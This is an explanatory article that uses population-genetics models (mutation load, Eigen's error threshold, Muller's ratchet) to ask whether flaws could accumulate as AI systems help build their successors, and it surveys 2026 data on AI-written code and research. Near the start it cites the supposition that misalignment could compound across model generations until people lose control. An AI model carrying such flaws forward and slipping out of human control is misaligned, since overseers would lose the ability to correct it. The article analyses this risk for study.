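# Mutation accumulation, Muller's ratchet and error thresholds as models of inherited flaws in AI-designed AI

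## Mutation, selection and chance in a line of descent

Population genetics describes mathematically how the genetic make-up of a population changes from one generation to the next. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright founded the field in the 1920s, and its researchers have studied harmful mutations ever since. No organism copies its genome perfectly, so offspring carry errors that their parents did not have, and most errors that have any effect are harmful. Selection works against the harmful ones because their carriers leave fewer offspring. But these errors can arise faster than selection removes them, and a line of descent can then get steadily worse.

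Could the same happen when AI systems design AI systems? *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a future in which the rare misalignment of today's models (behaviour that departs from what their makers intended) might "compound as the models build their successors" until people lose control of them. It also describes the opposite outcome, in which the models are aligned and capable enough to find safety solutions that people have not found. Here, a *lineage* is a line of descent, of bacteria or computer programs for example, in which each member is copied or designed from the one before. An *inherited flaw* is a defect that passes from one AI system to the successors built from it or by it. The biological models apply to a lineage of AI systems only if it meets their exact conditions.

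### The basic quantities

A *mutation* is a heritable change in the genome. If a bacterium miscopies one letter of the gene for an enzyme, the daughter cell that receives the faulty copy passes the error to all its descendants, unless a later mutation reverses it. A *deleterious* mutation lowers *fitness*, the expected number of offspring relative to others. Fitness includes both the chance of surviving to reproduce and the number of offspring after that (Baake and Gabriel, *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, 1999). Only the ratios between the fitnesses of different types affect selection, so killing the same fraction of every type does not change the competition between them.

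The *selection coefficient*, s, is the fraction by which one mutation reduces fitness. If a normal cell leaves 2 descendants on average and a mutant leaves 1.98, the mutant's fitness is 0.99 and s is 0.01. This difference is hard to see over a few generations, but it compounds. The ratio of mutants to normal cells falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 generations and to under 1% after 500.

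*U* is the average number of new deleterious mutations per genome per generation. If a genome has a million letters at which a change does harm, and copying introduces one error per ten million letters, *U* is 0.1 and a little under one offspring in ten has a new harmful mutation. Radiation, free radicals or heat can also cause mutations at any point in life. Baake and Gabriel treat these mutations in a separate version of the model and report that it typically gives very similar results.

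Chance plays a role because populations are finite. *Genetic drift* is change in the frequency of variants caused by luck in who reproduces. Suppose that each of N offspring draws its parent at random from N individuals. Each individual then has a probability of about 37% of leaving no offspring. A fitness advantage of 1% lowers that probability to about 36.4%, so whether a variant present in a single copy survives depends almost entirely on luck. Selection becomes dependable only once a variant has many copies.

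N here is the *effective population size*, the number of independent reproducers that determines how strongly chance acts, and it can be far smaller than the number of individuals. If an experimenter starts a culture from ten cells, lets it double seventeen times to 1.3 million and then cuts it back to ten, its effective size over the whole cycle is about 85.

The last distinction is between asexual inheritance and recombination. In *asexual inheritance*, the offspring gets the whole genome, flaws included, so no descendant can carry fewer flaws than its ancestor unless a chance mutation reverses one. *Recombination* mixes parts of the genomes of different parents. If one parent has a flaw only in gene A and the other only in gene B, and the two genes pass on independently, one child in four gets a working copy of both. Baake and Gabriel's models leave out recombination, as does the calculation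 that follows.

### Mutation-selection balance

Baake and Gabriel start from an equation that Haldane formulated in 1928. In their notation the frequency of type i in the next generation is

p′ᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ wⱼ pⱼ / w̄

where pⱼ is the present frequency of type j, wⱼ its fitness, vᵢⱼ the probability that an offspring of j is of type i, and w̄ the mean fitness of the population. Each type contributes in proportion to its numbers and its fitness, mutation redistributes the offspring among the types, and the division keeps the frequencies summing to one.

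Now let an individual's type be k, the number of deleterious mutations it carries. In this model, the population is so large that drift is negligible, reproduction is asexual, and mutations never reverse. Each mutation reduces fitness by the same fraction s and the effects multiply, so an individual with k mutations has fitness (1−s)^k. New mutations arise independently, and their number follows a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events) with mean U.

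Suppose that the number of mutations per individual at birth is Poisson with some mean θ, so that a share e^(−θ)θ^k/k! carries exactly k. Selection multiplies each share by (1−s)^k. Summing over all k gives the mean fitness, e^(−sθ), and dividing by it leaves another Poisson distribution, now with the smaller mean θ(1−s). Mutation then adds its own Poisson number with mean U, and the sum of two independent Poisson numbers is again Poisson. One full generation therefore only changes the mean:

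θ′ = θ(1−s) + U

Each generation, mutation adds an average of U deleterious mutations per individual and selection removes sθ, where θ is the mean number an individual carries and s is the fraction by which each one reduces fitness. The two cancel when θ = U/s, which is called *mutation-selection balance*. At this balance, the *fittest class*, the individuals with the fewest deleterious mutations (here none), makes up a share e^(−U/s) of the population, and mean fitness is e^(−sθ) = e^(−U).

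| U | s | Mutations per individual (U/s) | Share of the fittest class | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 37% | 0.905 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.905 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 1 in 485 million | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.368 |

In a very large population, fitness eventually stops declining. With U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, a lineage that starts from a flawless founder accumulates an average of ten mutations per individual, half of them in the first 69 generations. Its mean fitness falls from 1 to about 0.905 and stays there.

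The three upper rows of the table have the same mean fitness, although the harm done by each mutation differs twentyfold. Milder mutations persist longer and accumulate in greater numbers, which exactly offsets the smaller harm each one does. Members of the fittest class reproduce at 1/w̄ times the average rate, and a fraction e^(−U) of their offspring carry no new mutation. The class keeps a constant share of the population only if these two factors multiply to one, so w̄ must equal e^(−U) whatever the value of s. The shortfall in mean fitness, 1 − e^(−U), is the *mutation load*, which Baake and Gabriel describe as the unavoidable loss of fitness from the less-well-adapted individuals that mutation keeps producing.

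The equation tracks only proportions, so it doesn't show whether a population can survive its mutation load. Baake and Gabriel point out that absolute numbers must be included when a population is close to extinction. With U = 1, a species whose flawless members leave two offspring each would average about 0.74 offspring each and shrink.

The value of s does control the size of the fittest class, and here the assumption of an unlimited population becomes hard to defend. In a population of a million, the second row of the table implies about 45 flawless individuals. The third implies 0.002, so although the formula still gives an equilibrium, no real population of that size could be in it.

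### Three ways for the balance to fail

In 1971 the physical chemist Manfred Eigen, studying molecules that copy themselves, found that if fitness stops falling as flaws accumulate, there is a mutation rate above which selection cannot keep the fittest type even in an unlimited population. This rate is the *error threshold*. The geneticist Hermann Muller had argued in 1964 that in a finite population without recombination, chance will eventually eliminate the fittest class, which cannot then be rebuilt, and that this loss will recur. The process is called *Muller's ratchet*. In 1973 Tomoko Ohta proposed that *nearly neutral* mutations, those with N times s around 1 or less, can spread through an entire population by chance, almost unaffected by selection.

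Eigen's model depends on the mutation rate, Muller's on drift without recombination, and Ohta's on drift against weak selection. These differences matter for any comparison outside biology. A larger population slows Muller's ratchet and narrows the range of mutations that Ohta's argument covers, but it does not bring a lineage back below Eigen's threshold. Recombination can stop the ratchet, but Ohta's mechanism also operates in sexual species.

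### How far AI systems were building AI systems in late 2026

In a complete lineage of AI-designed AI, each system would design, train and test its successor, which would then do the same. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic as saying that each new Claude "could be built by the version before it", with no human involvement. No company claimed to have reached this point. Existing lineages were partial, with people building each generation and the previous generation's models doing a growing part of the work.

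Code is the easiest part to count. More than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026 came from Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reached production and that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated. Its engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

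A second measure, an index Anthropic published in September 2026, covers research as well as code. It rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large chunks of work under close direction. No measured area had reached full autonomy.

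In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is a model that acts on its own over many steps. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly cautions, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Hours are also a loose measure of work, since Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to a company workplace study that Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one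 human intervention.

All these figures come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a partial outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending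 on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. It adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November the company stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects of future models. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model probably had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. In its *Review of the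 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the earlier models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning line. Pace is less useful for modelling inherited flaws, however, because it indicates how quickly capabilities improve, whereas inheritance depends on how much of a successor's design comes from its predecessor. The shares of code written and work led by AI come closer to measuring that.

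The shares also don't show who chooses between designs. For AI systems, fitness is whatever determines which design is continued, and in 2026 people still made most of those decisions. OpenAI writes that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system; high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of its agents' output. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

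There are also signs that models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models came out ahead only about 20% of the time.

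Claude now also does part of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it merges. From a retrospective analysis, Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

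## The error threshold, where copying errors outrun selection

In the model of mutation-selection balance, a higher mutation rate makes the fittest class rarer but never removes it from an unlimited population. In Eigen's model of how much information a self-copying molecule can keep, the fittest type does disappear above the error threshold. In the simplest version, one sequence copies itself faster than all the others, which copy at the same speed however many errors they contain.

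### Deriving the threshold

Take a genome with L sites, and let p be the probability that copying changes any one of them. If errors at different sites are independent, a copy is perfect with probability

Q = (1 − p)^L

For small p, the probability that a copy contains no errors is close to e^(−pL). With p = 0.0001 and L = 10,000, a copy contains one error on average, and 37% of copies contain none.

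Let x be the share of the flawless type in the population, σ its fitness, and 1 the fitness of everything else. Mutations that happen to restore the flawless sequence are so rare that the derivation ignores them. The share in the next generation is then

x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x)

The numerator is the flawless type's perfect copies and the denominator is the mean fitness of the population. While the flawless type is rare, mean fitness is almost 1, so its share changes by a factor of about σQ per generation. It grows if σQ is greater than 1 and shrinks towards zero if σQ is less. When σQ exceeds 1, growth stops once mean fitness has risen to σQ, which gives a stable share of

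x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

The threshold lies where σQ = 1. Taking logarithms gives the longest genome that selection can maintain:

L = ln σ / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln σ / p

With p = 0.0001, a type that reproduces ten times as fast as its mutants (σ = 10) can have about 23,000 sites, while a type with a 5% advantage (σ = 1.05) can have only about 490. The maximum length is proportional to the logarithm of σ, so even a very large increase in σ raises it only moderately, whereas halving the error rate doubles it.

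For σ = 10 and p = 0.0001, the equilibrium changes with genome length as follows:

| Sites (L) | Perfect copies (Q) | Mean fitness | Share of the flawless type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 9.05 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3.68 | 30% |
| 20,000 | 13.5% | 1.35 | 3.9% |
| 23,000 | 10.03% | 1.003 | 0.03% |
| 24,000 | 9.1% | 1 | 0 |

The table shows no sudden collapse, although biologists call the loss of the best type beyond the threshold an *error catastrophe*. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) compares the change to walking from mountains down into plains. At 23,000 sites, selection still maintains the flawless type, but 9,997 of every 10,000 individuals carry errors. Eigen and Peter Schuster later named such a stable cloud of mutants a *quasispecies*.

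The formula creates a puzzle about the origin of life, which Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) call Eigen's paradox in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*. The first self-copying molecules had no enzymes to copy them accurately, so they had to be short, but short molecules could not encode such enzymes. Later work has eased the problem somewhat. Bull and colleagues cite an estimate, based on real RNA molecules that catalyse reactions, that a primitive organism could have kept a substantially larger genome than researchers had thought, partly because many changes to such molecules do no harm.

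Across living species, the mutation rate per site tends to fall roughly in inverse proportion to genome size, and some biologists took this as a sign that mutation rates evolved to stay below the error threshold. Baake and Gabriel object that this argument treats the whole genome as a single sequence with one superior version, an assumption they consider dubious at best.

### Which fitness landscapes have a threshold

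A *fitness landscape* assigns a fitness to every possible genome. In Eigen's simple single-peak landscape, one genome has high fitness and all the others share the same lower fitness. In the multiplicative landscape, each mutation reduces fitness by the same fraction s, and there is no error threshold, though the best type can still be extremely rare. With U = 10 and s = 0.1, the flawless class makes up e^(−100) of an unlimited population, or about 4 in 10^44. No real population could contain it, but its share is still above zero and changes smoothly with U.

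The difference between the two landscapes comes from how far fitness can fall. If the flawless type has fitness 1 and a fraction Q of its offspring are perfect copies, its share of the population holds steady when mean fitness equals Q and shrinks when mean fitness is higher. Mean fitness drops as flaws accumulate. On the endless slope it can always drop as far as Q, at which point the flawless type stops declining. But if no genome has a fitness below some floor f, mean fitness cannot fall below f either, so when Q is less than f, nothing halts the flawless type's decline. The threshold is therefore at Q = f. In Eigen's case the floor is 1/σ, which gives σQ = 1 again.

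With Q = e^(−U), the threshold is U = 0.69 if the fitness floor is half the best fitness, and U = 4.6 if the floor is one hundredth of the best. As the floor approaches zero, the threshold increases without limit.

Günter Wagner and Peter Krall proved a general version of this condition in 1993. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) reports their result as saying that a threshold exists if and only if no genotype is lethal. Bull and colleagues state the condition more exactly: every genotype's fitness must exceed the same positive value. The difference matters for the multiplicative landscape, which has no threshold even though none of its genotypes has zero fitness.

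Wilke names two assumptions behind the conclusion that a population keeps its best type on a fitness landscape without a floor. The population must be infinite, because chance removes the best type from a finite one. Selection must also be *soft*, meaning that population size stays constant however low mean fitness falls. The model, as Bull and colleagues describe it, also assumes that mutation moves genotypes down a single endless line, never backwards, and that all genotypes mutate at the same rate.

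Wilke concludes that viruses, which have many lethal mutants, cannot have an error threshold in Eigen's sense. That goes too far, because a genome can have some sites where any change kills and others where changes do limited harm. Suppose that n of the L sites are of the lethal kind. The best type and its living mutants both lose offspring through errors at those n sites, so these losses cancel when the two compete. The threshold then depends only on the remaining sites:

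σ(1 − p)^(L−n) = 1

Tejero and colleagues find that lethal sites move the threshold to a higher mutation rate but do not abolish it. Similarly, in the simulations of *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold*, Tripathi, Balagam and colleagues (2012) set the fitness of all genomes below a cut-off to zero, and the virus's estimated threshold hardly moved. A threshold therefore requires a region of living genomes in which further mutations do little additional damage.

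The same requirement explains the role of *epistasis*, in which one mutation's effect depends on which others are present. Baake and Gabriel report that in one family of smooth landscapes, a threshold appears if each additional mutation does less harm than the one before. There is no threshold if mutations act independently or if each does more harm than the last.

Fitness landscapes with several plateaus can have several thresholds. Bull and colleagues calculated an example with 40 sites, in which fitness fell in steps as mutations accumulated. At low mutation rates the flawless type persisted. Past the first threshold the population settled on genomes with 5 to 14 mutations, and past the second on genomes with 15 to 31. It never settled on the step with 1 to 4 mutations, which had the second-highest fitness but was too narrow to hold a population.

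### Back mutation, redundancy and population size

Any *back mutation* from a worse type to the best one removes the strict threshold, because mutation keeps recreating the best type. Bull and colleagues analyse this with two types. The better one has fitness 3 and loses half its offspring to mutation, and the worse one has fitness 2 and loses a quarter. Each leaves 1.5 unmutated offspring, so the pair is exactly at the threshold, and without back mutation the better type's share is zero. If one in a thousand of the worse type's offspring mutates back, the better type's equilibrium share is about 5%. If one in twenty does, it is about 28%. In a long genome, back mutation has a negligible effect because a random error has almost no chance of hitting the right site and making the right change.

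*Redundancy* means that many genomes produce the same result, so some mutations have no effect. If a fraction α of all single changes to the best type is harmless, the effective error rate is p(1−α), and the maximum length becomes about ln σ / (p(1−α)). With half of these changes harmless, the limits of 23,000 and 490 sites double. Redundancy among the worse types lowers the maximum length. The more interconnected genomes share the lower fitness, the fewer offspring that group loses to mutation, and the lower the mutation rate at which it displaces the best type.

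A finite population loses its best type at a somewhat lower mutation rate than an infinite one. The shift is roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the population size, according to simulations by Martin Nowak and Peter Schuster that Baake and Gabriel review, so a population a hundred times larger has a shift about a tenth as large. In the HIV-1 simulations by Tripathi and colleagues, the threshold rose as the number of infected cells grew from 100 to 10,000 and then levelled off. Near the threshold, some runs stayed close to the original sequence for all 10,000 generations, while others with the same settings stayed there for a time and then abruptly dispersed over all possible sequences.

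Muller's ratchet can remove the best type even below the threshold, but beyond it the loss is much faster because selection favours it.

Recombination raised the threshold in the HIV-1 simulations, but Bull and colleagues cite earlier work in which it lowered the threshold. They suggest this happened because almost every partner available to a flawless individual near the threshold is a mutant, so mixing breaks up flawless genomes more often than it rebuilds them.

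### Losing the best type and dying out

Many papers use "error catastrophe" to mean the extinction of a population. To separate error catastrophe from extinction, Bull and colleagues compare types by their *replacement rate*, the number of unmutated offspring each individual leaves. In one of their examples, type A has fitness 3, and a fraction 2μ of its offspring mutate into type B. Type B has fitness 2, and a fraction μ of its offspring mutate and die. The replacement rates are 3(1−2μ) for A and 2(1−μ) for B.

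At μ = 0.1, A leaves 2.4 unmutated offspring and B leaves 1.8, so A persists. The two rates meet at the error threshold, μ = 0.25, where both are 1.5. Above the threshold, the population loses A, its best type, but B still grows as long as μ is below 0.5, where its replacement rate falls to 1.

If the fitnesses are 1.5 and 1.1, the order reverses and the population dies out before B can displace A. A's replacement rate falls below 1 at μ = 0.17, while the two rates would not cross until μ = 0.21.

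The extinction condition for viruses appears in Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke (2007), in *Theory of Lethal Mutagenesis for Viruses*. A virus is certain to die out if every genotype produces, on average, less than one offspring that goes on to infect a new cell. At mutation-selection balance on the multiplicative landscape, mean fitness settles at e^(−U) times that of the best type. If the best type leaves R successful offspring when copying is perfect, the virus therefore dies out when

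R e^(−U) < 1

With R = 10, this happens when U exceeds 2.3. The formula looks almost identical to Eigen's σQ < 1, which may be one reason people confuse the two. But σ is the ratio of two types' fitness, while R is an absolute number of offspring. Anything that kills the same fraction of every type, such as an immune response, lowers R but leaves σ unchanged, so it brings extinction closer without moving the error threshold.

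Other models estimate the mutation rate that causes extinction. Chen and Shakhnovich (2009), in *Lethal Mutagenesis in Viruses and Bacteria*, simulated organisms whose proteins become less stable, on average, with each mutation and which die when any essential protein no longer folds. Extinction set in near 7 mutations per genome per replication for RNA viruses and at about half that for DNA-based organisms. These figures include harmless mutations, which U excludes. In *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* (2010), the critical rate depends on how mutations do their damage. If most of the damage comes from lethal mutations, the critical rate is the growth rate of the best genotype divided by the fraction of mutations that are lethal. Wylie and Shakhnovich (2012), in *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations*, show that the time to extinction depends jointly on U and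 the population size N.

### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, a type with lower fitness can outcompete a fitter one if it has greater *mutational robustness*, meaning that mutations harm its offspring less. Evolutionary biologists call this outcome *survival of the flattest*, picturing the fitter type on a tall, narrow peak and the more robust type on a low, broad hill. Copying errors throw many descendants of the type on the peak far down its sides, while descendants of the type on the hill stay near the top. If the errors are frequent enough, the descendants on the hill are fitter on average.

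Tejero and colleagues worked through a competition between two populations that cannot mutate into each other. The best type of population A has fitness 10, but it's fragile. The best type of population B has fitness 8 and is about half as sensitive to errors. The mutants of A have fitness 6 and those of B have fitness 5, and further errors do not harm either. Which population wins depends on the error rate per site:

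| Error rate per site | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.8% | A | Its best type copies fastest |
| 2.8% to 4.1% | B | Its best type loses fewer offspring to errors |
| Above 4.1% | A | Its mutants copy faster than B's best type can replace itself |

A goes through its own error catastrophe at an error rate of 3.4%, inside the range where B wins. Losing its best type later allows A to return, because further increases in the error rate harm that type but not A's mutants.

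From such examples Tejero and colleagues conclude that the error threshold is itself a case of survival of the flattest within one population. In Eigen's model the mutants as a group are the flattest type possible, because a mutant's offspring are always mutants of the same fitness. Their advantage over the best type is 1/(σQ) − 1, which is negative below the threshold, zero at it and positive above it. Selection therefore still operates at the threshold, contrary to the common description in which mutation simply overpowers it. Beyond the threshold, the best type loses because so few of its offspring inherit its higher fitness.

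The clearest tests use *digital organisms*, computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Wilke reviews experiments by Iñaki Comas and colleagues, who let a faster-copying program compete at different mutation rates with one that was more robust to mutation. The robust program consistently won at high rates, even in populations of only 250, and population size had little effect on the mutation rate at which it began to win. These results counter the objection that finite populations are too small for such effects because they can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes. Wilke suggests that the effect should become important when the population size times the mutation rate per genome is much greater than 1.

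Many RNA viruses make around one mutation per genome per copy, so even moderately large virus populations should meet the conditions for survival of the flattest. In 2005, however, Wilke knew of no experiment that had demonstrated the effect beyond doubt in RNA viruses. He expected it to be hard to detect because strong selection for a particular mutant easily hides it. *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* (Lauring and Andino, 2010) reported that researchers had observed it in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and in vesicular stomatitis virus, an RNA virus of livestock. These experiments support the general mechanism, but they don't establish a threshold within a single population, because experimenters who compete two known strains choose the alternative to the fitter strain in advance.

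O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010), in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, found that a higher mutation rate can favour viral genomes that are more robust to mutation. They also found that this is unlikely to greatly raise the mutation rate at which extinction becomes certain.

### Experiments with mutagens

If viruses live close to their error threshold, a drug that increases their copying errors might destroy them. Virologists call this approach *lethal mutagenesis*. *Arenaviruses and Lethal Mutagenesis* (2012) traces the experiments to John Holland and colleagues, who showed that poliovirus and vesicular stomatitis virus tolerate very little additional mutation. Baake and Gabriel put the tolerable increase at two to three times the natural rate. They presumed that the viruses had crossed their error threshold, but noted that such measurements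 are crude and do not show how the transition happens.

The best-known test is by Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001), in *RNA virus error catastrophe*. They treated poliovirus with ribavirin, an antiviral drug they had recently found to cause mutations in RNA viruses, to test the prediction that a modest increase in mutations would sharply reduce the number of viable viruses. Later papers give different figures for the effect in poliovirus. For a fourfold increase in mutation rate, Lauring and Andino report a 95% drop in viral titre, the concentration of infectious virus, while Tripathi and colleagues report a 70% loss of infectivity.

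There is good evidence that mutation caused at least part of this loss. When two groups searched for poliovirus that could withstand ribavirin, both found a variant with a single change in its copying enzyme. The variant made fewer copying errors than the normal virus and was less sensitive to the drug. It was also less fit in direct competition and less able to reach the nervous system of infected mice. But besides causing mutations, ribavirin reduces the supply of one RNA building block and alters the immune response, and *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* (2022) still describes its mechanism as largely elusive.

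Even if mutation caused all the damage, the experiment would show a population heading for extinction, not an error threshold. A threshold would require a more robust type to displace the fittest one and keep reproducing, and a fall in infectivity cannot show that. Wilke considers "error threshold" at best a misnomer for lethal mutagenesis. But usage has not settled, and *Lethal mutagenesis of an RNA plant virus via lethal defection* (2018) still treats lethal mutagenesis and entry into error catastrophe as the same thing.

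The number of mutations does not reliably predict extinction. Lauring and Andino describe studies by Pedro Lowenstein and colleagues in which the two were imperfectly correlated, and populations on the verge of extinction varied widely in how many mutations they carried. Heavily mutated genomes can also interfere with the copying of healthier ones. A population can therefore collapse while many of its genomes are still in reasonable condition, which neither Eigen's formula nor the extinction condition covers.

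Experiments with T7, a DNA virus that infects bacteria, show that populations can persist under a high mutation rate. Springman and colleagues reported in 2010 that T7 adapted under a high imposed mutation rate. *Experimental evolution of UV resistance in a phage* describes a related experiment, in which researchers put T7 through repeated cycles of ultraviolet exposure and sequenced the population. After 11 cycles they found rare mutations at nearly 11,000 of the genome's roughly 40,000 sites, with about 49 in the average genome. A single-letter change and a large deletion, of a kind also seen in other adaptations of T7, had also become common. After 30 cycles four changes were common, two of them new, and the virus was still reproducing.

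This is evidence that the population survived with a large load of mutations. It doesn't show a threshold, because the common changes were candidates for resistance, so selection was probably spreading improvements at the same time. Eigen's model has no improvements, since it starts with the best type already present.

In 2005, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann knew of no experiment that had demonstrated an error threshold, and they explained why one is hard to demonstrate. If a population shifts to different genomes when the mutation rate rises, a threshold is only one possible cause. Chance may have spread harmful mutations, the extra mutations may have helped the population find better genomes, or the mutagen may have changed what selection favours.

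One proposed test uses two competitors that the experimenter knows beforehand. Both are RNA molecules that join other RNA strands together, one with about 70 essential bases and the other with about 40. If the longer molecule works slightly better, there should be an error rate above which the shorter one replaces it. This threshold is calculated as in Eigen's model, but using only the difference of 30 bases. For a 10% advantage, the threshold is ln(1.1)/30, or about 0.003 errors per base, and for a 50% advantage it is about 0.01.

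### What the model needs

A line of descent has an error threshold of the kind Eigen described only under the following conditions:

- Copying introduces new errors in every generation at a steady rate, and the number of errors grows with the length of what it copies.
- Types differ in fitness, and these differences stay fixed. Wilke notes that the conclusions fail if the fitness of a type depends on how common the other types are.
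- Worse types lose less to further errors than the best type does. In the simplest models this means a positive floor under fitness, and in models with lethal mutations it means a region of viable genomes in which more errors do little additional harm.
- Almost nothing restores the best type once it is gone. Back mutation must be very rare, and no stored copy may re-enter the population.
- No better type is waiting to appear, so that mutation can only do harm.
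- The population is large enough for selection, not chance, to decide the outcome.
- The population has time to approach equilibrium. The threshold describes where a population ends up, and just above it the best type disappears only slowly.

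## Muller's ratchet and the loss of the fittest class

On the multiplicative landscape, which has no error threshold, an infinite population always keeps some flawless individuals. A finite population can lose them by chance, and without recombination it cannot get them back. Muller called this "an irreversible ratchet mechanism" (quoted in Igelbrink, González Casanova and colleagues, 2023, *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime*). Biologists have since used the ratchet to explain why sexual reproduction is so common despite its disadvantages, and why Y chromosomes, which mostly do not recombine, have degenerated.

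### One click in Haigh's model

John Haigh first modelled the ratchet mathematically in 1978. *How often does the ratchet click?* (Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2007) describes his model. Every generation has N individuals, and each independently picks one parent from the previous generation with probability proportional to the parent's fitness. The other rules are the same as in the model of mutation-selection balance.

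Suppose that the fittest class has n members, and that W is the mean fitness of the population relative to that class. A new individual joins the class only if it picks one of those n parents, which has probability n/(NW), and gains no mutation, which has probability e^(−U). The expected size of the class in the next generation is therefore

n′ = n e^(−U) / W

At mutation-selection balance W equals e^(−U), so on average the fittest class neither grows nor shrinks. But the size of a class of n individuals varies by about √n from one generation to the next, which is about 3% for a class of 1,000. A class of three has a 5% chance of disappearing in a single generation, and a class of one has a 37% chance.

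Once the fittest class is empty, it stays empty, because in Haigh's model no mutation reverses an earlier one. The class with one more mutation then becomes the fittest, a change known as a click of the ratchet.

The new fittest class usually starts out larger than the old one. With N = 10,000, U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, a balanced population has on average 67 individuals without mutations and about 340 with one. After the first click, those 340 become the fittest class. The class then shrinks because no mutation-free parents remain to replenish it with mutated offspring, and because mean fitness has not yet fallen far enough for the class to maintain its size. By Haigh's calculation, it falls to about 110 after 80 generations. It then settles around 67, as the old class did, and the whole population is 2% less fit.

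The pace of the decay depends on how widely the population is spread. In the continuous-time version of the model that Etheridge and colleagues analyse, the mean number of mutations per individual rises on average by

U − sV

per generation, where V is the variance of that number across the population. At balance V is U/s, so the rise is zero. A click cuts off the best end of the distribution, V drops below U/s, and the mean climbs until the population has regained its old spread one mutation further down. Since V cannot be negative, mutations never accumulate faster than U per generation in the long run. With U = 0.1 this allows at most one click every ten generations.

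### The size of the fittest class

Since a share e^(−U/s) of the population is free of mutations at mutation-selection balance, the fittest class in a population of N has an expected size of

n0 = N e^(−U/s)

With N = 10,000 and U = 0.1, n0 is about 1,350 if each mutation reduces fitness by 5%, 67 if it reduces fitness by 2%, and 0.45 if it reduces fitness by 1%. Making each mutation's effect five times smaller therefore shrinks the fittest class about three-thousandfold.

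In Haigh's numerical results, the average time between clicks grew in proportion to n0 as long as n0 lay between 1 and about 25. He summarised them in an empirical formula:

4n0 + 7 ln(U/s) + 2/s − 20 generations

For s = 0.02 this gives about 360 generations per click, although an n0 of 67 is outside the range he examined. Later simulations by Isabel Gordo and Brian Charlesworth showed that ratchets with the same large n0 can run at very different speeds.

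Without selection, drift would take on the order of n0 generations to empty a class of n0 members. Selection needs on the order of 1/s generations to bring a shrunken class back to its usual size. When n0 is much larger than 1/s, selection almost always restores the class before drift can empty it, but when n0 is around 1/s or smaller, drift can empty it first.

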